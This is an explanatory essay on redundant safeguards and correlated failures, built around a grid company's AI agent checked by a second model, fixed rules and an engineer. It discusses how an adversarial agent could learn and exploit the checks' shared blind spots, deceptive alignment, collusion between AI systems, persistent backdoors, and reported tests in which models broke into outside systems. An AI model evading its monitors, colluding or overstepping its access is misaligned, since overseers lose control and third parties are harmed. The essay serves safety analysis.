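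The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that redundancy can be worthwhile even when failures are dependent. With a fixed budget, a developer can write three ordinary versions of a program that vote, or put all the effort into one excellent version. On the 1986 data, the excellent version would have to fail 19 times less often than an ordinary one to match the three. Hatton concluded that the known gap between ordinary and state-of-the-art software was smaller than that, which favoured the three versions, and that their advantage would grow as the reliability target rose.

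Littlewood and colleagues, who calculated the figure of 19, agree that voting helps on average but don't trust the general rule. The figure changes a lot with the choice of programs. Removing the worst of the 27 programs lowers the improvement from voting to 11 times, and removing the worst nine raises it to 47 times. In the NASA experiment, the improvement ranged from about 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated, and it was lowest where the programs were most reliable. A developer who wants to use Hatton's argument therefore needs a measurement from programs like their own.

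### Twelve models on 224 problems

Both of those experiments used a single problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests. They then took pairs of the remaining faulty solutions and compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each solution's failures fell at random.

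On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. The figure was 72% on tests at the limits of the problem, such as the largest allowed input. The comparison assumes that all tests in each group are equally hard, so some of this excess only reflects differences in difficulty. The overlap still matters to someone who relies on the programs, because redundancy gives no protection on the few hard tests that every program fails.

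Voting raised the share of problems solved without a single failed test from 88% for one solution to 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. The researchers calculated that these increases were only 43% and 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of that gain with three solutions and 69% with five.

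Safeguards that fail on mostly different test cases can still share a weakness. When the researchers read 34 faulty solutions to one problem, they found 16 different patterns of failure, but most came from the same mistake. The programs had used only overall quantities, such as the grid's size, when the answer depended on how values were laid out on the grid. Two of the company's checks might likewise miss different planted changes because of a shared weakness, and another set of changes might then get past both.

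No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS alone scored 98%, and the strongest mixed pair scored 97%. Weaker models that share a mistake can outvote a stronger one that doesn't make it, so it's worth testing the best model alone before using a vote. This problem doesn't arise when each check can block a change by itself, because an extra check can't overrule a better check's decision to block, though it can add false alarms.

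Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost, so their percentages may not hold for the strongest current systems. They argue that errors should be most independent on clear, self-contained problems, because real software adds ambiguity that everyone might misread.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected from random guessing.

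Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, a measure of agreement that adjusts for accuracy.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer, and the researchers will count this as a shared mistake. The overlap still matters, because tempting wrong options are hard cases, and a company that uses several models can run into similar cases in its own work.

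More similar mistakes don't have to mean more joint failures. If two checks each miss a share p of harmful changes and have error consistency k, then:

> share that both miss = p² + k × p × (1 − p)

With a miss rate (p) of 10% and an error consistency (k) of 0.37, two of the grid checks miss the same 4.4% of harmful changes. Suppose better models halve the miss rate to 5%, but their error consistency rises to 0.6. Joint misses would then fall to 3.1%, a drop of less than a third, even though each model's own misses halved.

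Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers filling the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by all 20. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% were. Some of those people may have been poor candidates whom every employer was right to reject, so this isn't an error rate, but the 20 rankings were still worth far fewer than 20 independent ones.

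The result most relevant to the grid company's second model comes from Goel and colleagues, who asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen 41%.

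Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that would give the same wrong answer as the model it is judging will mark that answer as right. If the grid company's agent and its second model come from the same developer, the second model may be most likely to accept the mistakes that the agent makes most often. The company can test this by planting harmful changes that the agent produced by mistake as well as ones written by staff, and comparing how many of each the second model accepts.

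### From wrong answers to missed dangers

These experiments counted faulty programs and wrong exam answers. None measured how often several safeguards let the same dangerous action through, so the company can't use a figure such as 19 times or 60% to support its safety claim.

The groups in these studies were also more alike than the company's grid checks are. The students all worked from one specification, and most of the later studies compared language models with each other. The company uses a model, a set of fixed rules and a person. These three checks may share fewer mistakes than three models would, or they may all pass a bad change because nothing about it looks wrong. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

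The company should calculate overlap on harmful changes alone, because a harmful change reaches the grid only when every check misses it. Two checks can share most of their false alarms but few of their misses, or the reverse, and a single score for all their errors would hide the difference.

Choosing realistic cases will probably be the hardest part. Knight and Leveson generated their million inputs to match what engineers at Boeing considered realistic for the program. Nobody has a comparable description of the harmful changes an AI agent might propose, so a planted test measures overlap only on the cases its writers thought of. An outsider who plants instructions for the agent would look for changes that all three checks miss.

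The company should also save some of the planted changes for a second test. After the first test, it will adjust the checks to catch the changes that got through. If it then repeated the test with the same changes, it would find fewer joint misses even if the checks were no better at catching anything else.

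## Look for anything that could defeat several safeguards at once

The planted changes show how often the grid company's checks fail together during the test, but they can't reveal a common cause that was absent then. Suppose the second model, the fixed rules and the engineer's approval screen all run on one server, and the company's software lets a change through whenever a check doesn't respond. If the server is down for a total of one day a year, a test that takes an afternoon will almost certainly miss the problem. But if the agent keeps working while the server is down, about 0.03 harmful changes a year will go live as a result, however well the checks work the rest of the time. That is more than a quarter of the company's limit.

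Planting ten times as many changes that afternoon wouldn't help, because the server would be running for all of them. Other common causes could arise later. The company might train the second model on the engineer's past decisions, which would teach it to miss whatever the engineer misses, or buy a more capable agent whose mistakes are harder for everyone to spot. To find such causes before they do damage, someone has to work out what each check depends on.

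### From single components to shared causes

A standard method for this is *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). It works forwards from one component to the harm, whereas a fault tree works backwards from the harm. For each way the component could fail, the analyst writes down the causes, the effects, and what might prevent it. An extended version also ranks the failures by severity and probability.

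*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives an example of how training on human feedback could fail. Training that rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers can lead to *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals. The system later takes harmful actions. The paper rates the severity of this failure as catastrophic, its probability as low but not zero, and the chance of detecting it as extremely low.

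An FMEA examines one component at a time, so it can list the same cause under three components without anyone noticing the repetition. The grid company can avoid this by listing each cause once and asking which checks it could defeat.

| Condition | Second model | Fixed rules | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading comment in the code | Could fail | Works | Could fail |
| New kind of edit that no rule covers | Works | Could fail | Works |
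| Engineer has too many changes to review | Works | Works | Could fail |
| Shared server stops responding | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail |
| Two edits that are harmful only together | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail |

The server outage and the paired edits need attention first, since either could defeat all three checks. The company can make its software block changes when a check doesn't respond, which would deal with the outage. Paired edits are harder to deal with, but the second model could read each change alongside those from the previous month.

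A shared supplier might deserve its own row. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers companies that use AI models to write, defend and test software. It warns that if all three models come from the same source, some defects will be hard to see at every stage. It recommends that a human expert check the models' verdicts independently.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai made a table of this kind for methods of building AI systems that don't want to cause harm, or can't. By *failure mode* they mean a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They leave out conditions that threaten only one narrow family of techniques, because another technique can cover for those. Their seven techniques are:

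- **Human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer.
- **AI feedback (RLAIF):** another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor could.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it.
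- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside the model that track concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then uses the combined result to train a stronger AI.

The seven failure modes are:

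- **Safety tax:** safety costs so much money or performance that developers won't or can't pay for it.
- **Capability jump:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models tend strongly towards deceptive alignment from early in their training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine the people who rely on them to check each other.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
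- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
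| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

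AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. These three techniques are also the easiest to add to the way companies already train models, which is partly why they fail together. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. They cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a combination of human feedback, training on good examples and training against attacks failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

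Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. According to the table, bad generalisation is the only condition that clearly defeats both. No condition clearly defeats both Scientist AI and representation engineering. But the table lists each condition separately, and two may occur together. If models are both deceptive and inclined to collude, deception could defeat representation engineering while collusion defeats debate. A model that hides its goals from people seems likely to collude, so this combination may not be rare.

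The entries are the authors' judgements, based on how each technique works and on earlier research. They did not measure how often any technique fails, so a "yes" could mean a small risk or a near certainty. They call the analysis highly exploratory and uncertain.

The paper's text also disagrees with its table in places. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says AIs working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. Correcting the table would raise the technique's number of failure modes from two to four. The text calls a capability jump a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks it "unclear". The discussion says representation engineering is prone only to deception, but the table and the earlier analysis add bad generalisation. The discussion also gives the technique a moderate safety tax, while the table gives it none to worry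 about.

Dung and Mai suggest that governments fund Scientist AI and iterated amplification because, by their count, these have the fewest failure modes, and private companies are unlikely to accept the safety tax. With the correction, iterated amplification would have more failure modes than representation engineering. The correction does less to weaken the case for Scientist AI, which they already considered the more tractable of the two.

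They also want research on combining debate with representation engineering, though nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Another priority is to study how models generalise from alignment training, since this could undermine every technique but one. They suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method designed to prevent that.

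Some of these techniques can't simply be combined. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but most current models learn their abilities first. Scientist AI needs a new design, although its proposers say it could also serve as a guardrail for another system. The paper leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, so it has no rows for checks like the grid company's.

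Dung told the online magazine Foom that he was surprised and concerned that this basic work had been left to two academics. He said there has been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI.

### An opponent who looks for the hard cases

Harmful changes can be deliberate. An outsider might plant instructions for the grid agent, or the agent might have aims of its own, and either could choose which changes to propose.

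In the example with 5% hard cases, an opponent that always finds them gets 73% of its attempts past all three checks, compared with 3.7% of harmful changes in general. The company could meet its limit only if such attempts came no more than once every seven years. Adding similar checks would be impractical, since it would take 44 checks in all to bring the opponent's success rate below 1%.

Checks with different weaknesses do much better. If no change is hard for more than one check, about 0.3% of the opponent's attempts succeed. But this assumes the opponent can only choose among the kinds of change that already occur. Someone who knows the checks' weaknesses can put a misleading comment and an edit that no rule covers in the same change, which rarely happens by accident.

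A reader of Foom's article on Dung and Mai objected that studying whether failures are correlated doesn't matter if an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen together. The article's writer accepted the criticism.

Given this objection, a low measured correlation is poor evidence of safety against an opponent. The analysis is still useful because an opponent needs a change that passes every check, and some sets of checks let through far fewer such changes than others. The company should look at how its checks perform on the worst cases it can construct, and put less weight on their average score. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends this for the whole field, arguing that the 0.1% of cases a model fails are more informative than a score of 99.9% because a safety claim has to rule those failures out.

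An AI opponent may have advantages that a human outsider lacks. The grid agent does 10,000 tasks a year and can see which of its proposals the checks reject, so it gets a lot of information about the checks just by doing its work. It may also have the same blind spots as the second model, and could exploit them without the two communicating. Human attackers are already a serious problem. Dung and Mai note that, despite massive efforts, people can still get language models to ignore their safeguards.

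### One strong safeguard or many weak ones

If an opponent can get through any number of weak layers, a company might do better to spend its whole budget on one strong safeguard. A government that knows of undisclosed flaws can get past consumer firewalls and antivirus software, however many the company installs. More layers make a system harder to understand, and they can interfere with each other or give an attacker more to exploit. Researchers may also keep building minor safeguards because the main problem seems too hard.

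Suppose the grid company could buy a strong check that misses only 1% of harmful changes, even hard ones, but has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that the opponent can use every time. The table gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds when the opponent always finds the hard cases.

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Three ordinary checks | 73% |
| One strong check | 6% |
| One strong check and three ordinary ones | 4.3% |
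| Two strong checks with independent flaws | 0.4% |

The strong check is far better than the three ordinary ones, and adding them to it helps only a little. Using two strong checks is the best arrangement by a wide margin.

This is close to how safety engineers reply to critics of layering. They build the best barrier they can, assume it is still imperfect, and add another. They don't use defence in depth as a reason to accept weak barriers. The critics answer that budgets are limited, so money for a second layer often has to come from the first. That is true, but it favours a single strong safeguard only if the company can get one and can tell that it is strong.

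Both conditions are hard to meet. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, because training, guardrails and formal verification each leave important failures possible. The paper accepts that success remains possible in restricted settings, and a company that limits its grid agent to a few kinds of edit might have such a setting. Dung and Mai point out that even a mathematical proof of safety could fail in practice if it used too narrow a definition of safety.

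People who favour many partial safeguards argue that an intelligent opponent doesn't know every safeguard in advance and can't easily find out without setting off an alarm. Some safeguards also limit the opponent's abilities, for example by restricting its computing power, which makes the others harder to beat. Bridge builders and software companies rely on safety margins, overlapping protections and a lot of testing. Nobody builds an indestructible bridge, and few companies try to prove that their software is secure.

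Secrecy helps the grid company only if it acts on the alarms. Suppose the opponent doesn't know which changes are hard, so 3.7% of its attempts succeed. Each blocked attempt has some chance of alerting the company, which then ends the attack for good.

| Chance that a blocked attempt ends the attack | Chance that the opponent eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 28% |
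| 1% | 79% |

The company could easily be near the bottom of this table. It already blocks nearly ten harmful changes a year that are honest mistakes, so an attack may look like another mistake. It should investigate every harmful change it blocks, though staff would first have to separate these from the nearly 600 safe changes that the checks also reject each year.

The table also assumes that the opponent starts with no knowledge of the safeguards and learns nothing from its failures. An agent that can read the code of the fixed rules already knows a good deal about them, and one that knows the hard cases will probably succeed on its first attempt. So the argument for many partial safeguards holds only if the opponent has little information and the company notices its attempts. Anyone who relies on this argument should check which files the agent can open.

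### Godzilla and Mega-Godzilla

Listing failure modes can create false confidence. In *Godzilla Strategies*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares using one AI to oversee another with asking Godzilla, the giant film monster, to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He makes the same comparison for plans in which two AIs debate each other or one AI helps design the next.

Wentworth accepts that known failure modes are useful for guiding research, but he worries that people will think such a plan works once it handles all of them. The mayor of Tokyo should reject the Godzilla plan even if she can't find a mistake in it, because something nobody thought of will go wrong. People won't be able to recover, because they used an AI overseer to spot problems they couldn't spot themselves, so they can't tell when it has missed one.

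Many engineers replied that they routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computer memory corrects its own errors, and data centres keep running when disks fail. The overseer is often much simpler than the system it monitors. A small circuit can restart a frozen computer without tracking what the computer was doing, and a program can often check a plan that it could not have produced.

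These methods work well on failures that are random and mostly independent. A checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, will usually reveal accidental damage, but someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. Engineers can also use mathematical theory to determine exactly which errors an error-correcting code can detect and repair, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI oversight.

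The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Wentworth mainly objects to plans that rely primarily on one AI to save us from another, and he assumes that people can't notice or undo its mistakes. The grid company has an engineer who can read the code, and it could restore the old software after a bad change. The engineers' reply depends on checking being much easier than doing. Dung and Mai list the opposite condition, hard evaluation, as a failure mode of four of their seven techniques.

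In the grid system, the second model is a small version of Wentworth's Godzilla, while the fixed rules are more like the circuit that restarts a computer. That is a reason to keep the rules simple, even though a more sophisticated check might score better on the planted changes. If the agent's edits became too complicated for the engineer to follow, Wentworth's objection would fully apply to the company.

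### Multiplying humanity's chances

Cappelen and Hawthorne, two of the philosophers behind the argument about the rock climber, have also applied the arithmetic of redundant safeguards to the survival of humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways that people might survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
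- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- **Oversight:** some of it does have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

They treat these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese, any one of which is enough to prevent destruction. "Destruction" includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy. They estimate the probability of destruction by applying the product rule to the failures of the four layers.

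| Estimate | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The first four percentages in each row are the chances that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed. The paper describes the strong optimist as unreasonable and concludes that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus works would still need to give alignment and oversight a 75% chance that at least one works, if both plateaus fail, to get the risk down to 5%. For someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance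 of working, the paper puts the risk at about 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%.

Each probability in the formula is conditional on the earlier failures, so the formula doesn't assume independence. But these conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. The introduction calls the challenges facing the four stories "structurally independent", which encourages readers to judge each one separately. The paper later acknowledges that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Alignment and oversight both depend on fallible people and devices, and an AI system in conflict with humanity is harder to align and control.

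The effect can be large. Suppose we think AI safety is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one. If it is easy, every layer has a 90% chance of working, and if it is hard, every layer has a 10% chance. Each layer judged alone then has a 50% chance, just as for the moderate optimist. But the chance that all four fail is 33%, about five times the moderate optimist's 6.25%. A failure of the first layer suggests that the problem is hard, so the second layer's chance of working drops to 18%. A moderate optimist who has taken the earlier failures into account can still defend 50% at every step, but few people will find that easy. Grossi (2025) also argues, in *What are the odds*, that for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the probability of destruction is higher than it first appears because of how the layers relate to each other.

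A safeguard that works can also weaken another. The authors suggest that a serious accident might persuade governments to ban further research. In their example, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody sees the need for a ban, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Better oversight would then have weakened the cultural plateau. In their reply to critics, they say they favour making use of accidents that happen, and that nothing in the proposal supports causing them.

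In a commentary on the paper, Dung objects that its four stories may not cover every possibility, such as a world where many powerful AI systems hold each other in check. Every missing story makes the estimate too high, so he treats it as an upper bound. Adding up the known ways that AI could destroy humanity gives a lower bound, because that list will be incomplete too. He suggests using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

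Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add the balance among AI systems as a fifth story, but they doubt that the omissions matter much. If you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, they say, the friend probably won't stay away for a reason you didn't list. But their result is an upper bound only if the four conditional probabilities are sound. Someone who put 50% at every step without allowing for dependence could get 6.25% when the true figure was higher, even with some survival stories missing.

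Like Dung's list of ways that AI could destroy humanity, the grid company's list of shared causes omits any cause that nobody thought of, so a total risk calculated from it will tend to be too low.

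## Compare the estimate with tests and operating experience

The grid company should also check its calculation against what happens in operation. It estimates that, with the same three checks, 0.01 harmful changes a year will go live if the checks fail independently, and 0.37 if 5% of harmful changes are hard cases. Suppose the agent works for a year and no harmful change goes live. The chance of such a year is 99% under the first estimate and 69% under the second, so a manager who began by thinking them equally likely should now give the first a 59% chance. Ten clean years would be much stronger evidence for the first estimate, because they would have only a 2.5% chance under the second.

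### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for working out how much a clean record proves. Suppose every task has the same small chance, p, of putting a harmful change on the grid, regardless of what happened on other tasks. The chance that n tasks in a row pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants the largest p that a clean record doesn't make implausible, so it sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

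> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. So with no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the company would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Claim | Failure-free tasks needed | Years at 10,000 tasks a year |
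|---|---|---|
| At most one harmful change a year (1 task in 10,000) | 30,000 | 3 |
| The company's limit (1 task in 100,000) | 300,000 | 30 |
| The estimate for independent checks (1 task in a million) | 3 million | 300 |

Even if the true failure rate is one in a million, a tenth of the limit, there is a 26% chance that the system fails this test because a harmful change goes live during the 300,000 tasks. After one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs 47 years of operation instead of 30.

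The rule also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they would notice only half of the harmful changes that go live, a record with no known failures supports a bound of 6/n, and the waiting time doubles.

Testing the checks with planted harmful changes could take a few weeks instead of 30 years of operation. In operation, only 1 task in 1,000 involves a harmful change, so the other 999 don't test whether the checks can stop one. If the company plants 300 harmful changes and none gets past all three checks, the upper bound on the checks' joint miss rate is 1 in 100, which meets the limit's requirement. But the claim then depends on the planted changes resembling real ones, and on the agent still proposing about ten harmful changes a year.

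### Failure rates too low to test

The grid company's limit is lenient by aircraft standards. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. On average, testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. One failure also gives little information about the failure rate. In an example where the engineers wait for three failures, testing 10,000 copies takes 342 years.

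Developers usually fix bugs as they find them and then test again, so debugging is a clear case of many small improvements. In an older experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, five rounds of fixes cut one program's failures from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend to estimate how long it would take to reach one failure in a billion hours, for a program that handles one input a minute. The developers would have to remove about 17 bugs. The last would be so rare that finding it would take around 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 19 to 66 years.

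Even if every fix helps, each remaining bug takes longer to find than the one before. The calculation assumes that this trend continues, which nobody could confirm without doing the testing.

Redundancy can reduce the testing a system needs if its programs fail independently. Suppose a system runs three programs once a second and uses the majority result, and each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, and each program would need only a modest amount of testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the system's chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

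Testing for independence doesn't solve the problem. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, any two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would most likely show no coincident failures, so the engineers might conclude that the programs are independent and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Ruling out such rare coincident failures would take as long as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence at ordinary failure rates but can never establish it at extremely low ones.

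Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a test with no failures. Someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate should give a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing about an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Anyone who expects it to last a billion hours must have been almost certain of that before the test, so their confidence has to come from other evidence.

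In conventional engineering, that evidence is a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for today's AI, and they think testing alone is inadequate for anything beyond everyday risks. They would rather surround the AI with simpler guards that engineers can understand, and base the safety argument on those. The company's fixed rules are such a guard. Tests can also show whether the three checks together meet the company's limit of 1 miss in 100, but they can't show that an AI system has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe on any task.

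### When earlier results stop counting

A clean record is evidence of safety only while the system and its use stay the same. If the company replaces the agent's model every six months, no model completes more than 5,000 tasks, so a clean record for one model rules out only rates above six harmful changes a year. The company could pool the records if it knew that each new model was at least as safe as the last.

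That assumption can fail badly. Anthropic tested several of its Claude models in a simulated hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as breaking into an outside organisation's system. Four earlier models did so in 21% to 39% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, but the differences between models are large.

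Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other because employees found it much more usable, and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the usual variation between runs. The company now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. Tests that can't distinguish a small change from noise may also miss the first sign of a serious problem.

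Changing how people use a model can matter just as much. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during a hacking test can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. A good record with those protections is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave without them.

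A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The usual worry is that it will then behave better than it would in real work, which makes the test too reassuring. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, however, models caused severe harm only after writing, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. They might have behaved better in a real setting, which would make the test too alarming, or they might have persuaded themselves that the real setting was fake too. Anthropic says it is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

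This matters less for the company's planted changes, because they test the checks, not the agent. But if the company uses a simulated grid to estimate how often the agent proposes harmful changes, it should compare that estimate with how often the checks block harmful changes in real work.

### How aviation became so safe

Commercial aviation is the strongest evidence that small improvements can add up to very high reliability. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) found that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell 39-fold, roughly halving every nine years, and no single invention produced the change. Engines became more reliable, cockpit systems began to warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft, and airlines changed how crews train and work together.

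Airlines can measure very low risks because they make more than 30 million flights a year. Even at Barak's rate of one fatal accident in 16 million flights, there would be about two a year to learn from. The rule of three requires around 48 million flights without a fatal accident to support a bound that low, which the industry could complete in less than two years. The grid company would need 300 years to support a weaker bound of one in a million tasks.

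The industry also learns from each crash. Independent investigators recover the flight recorders and publish the causes, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same type. Airlines keep a design in service for decades, so the lessons apply to planes still flying. Most failures are survivable. A plane that loses an engine can usually land, and engineers can find out why the engine stopped. Even after a crash that kills everyone on board, the rest of the industry can act on what investigators find.

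Safety seems to depend on these institutions as well as on the machines. Airlines worldwide fly many of the same aircraft types, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–22 the death risk was more than 30 times as high in the countries with the worst records as in the safest ones.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a good safety record may not carry over when a design changes. Earlier 737s had a long record of safe flight, but it included no experience with the new model's flight-control software. One MAX crashed in October 2018, and another crashed less than five months later, while investigators were still examining the first crash. The two crashes killed 346 people.

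AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its planes. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a new technology can improve through failure and recovery where people can tolerate some failures. They don't think this applies directly to systems whose failure would be irreversible, though developers of those could still learn from near misses. The grid company can follow aviation's example only if it can undo bad changes quickly and investigates the ones its checks block.

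### The loss of power at Fukushima

Nuclear power has many of the same advantages, including slow design change and strict regulation, but a common cause still defeated several layers of protection at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck offshore. Three of the plant's six reactors were running, and they shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so operators still needed electricity to cool it and monitor its condition. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, but the diesel generators started as they should have.

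About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami around 14 metres high reached the plant. TEPCO, the plant's operator, had prepared for about 6 metres. Most of the generators and much of the switchgear, the equipment that directs power, were in basements. The water flooded both and wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators.

The plant did have some diversity. Three of the generators were air-cooled and didn't need the seawater pumps. Two of these stayed dry, but water flooded the switchgear that connected them to the reactors, so they couldn't supply power to them. The third, at reactor 6, kept working, as did its switchgear. Operators used it to power reactors 5 and 6, and neither melted down.

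Batteries were the next layer, but the flood disabled those at reactors 1 and 2, leaving operators in the dark without most of their instruments. The batteries at reactor 3 survived but ran down after more than a day. The fuel in all three reactors melted over the following days, and hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in several buildings. One was the building of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core but shared exhaust pipes with reactor 3 that let hydrogen in.

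Routine tests could show that the generators would start, and on the day of the accident they did. The failure counts from such tests, which engineers use to estimate a beta factor, could not show what would happen when the basements flooded. A study of how the site might flood could show this, and TEPCO had done one. In 2008 it calculated a possible wave of more than 15 metres, but by 2011 it had not raised the plant's defences.

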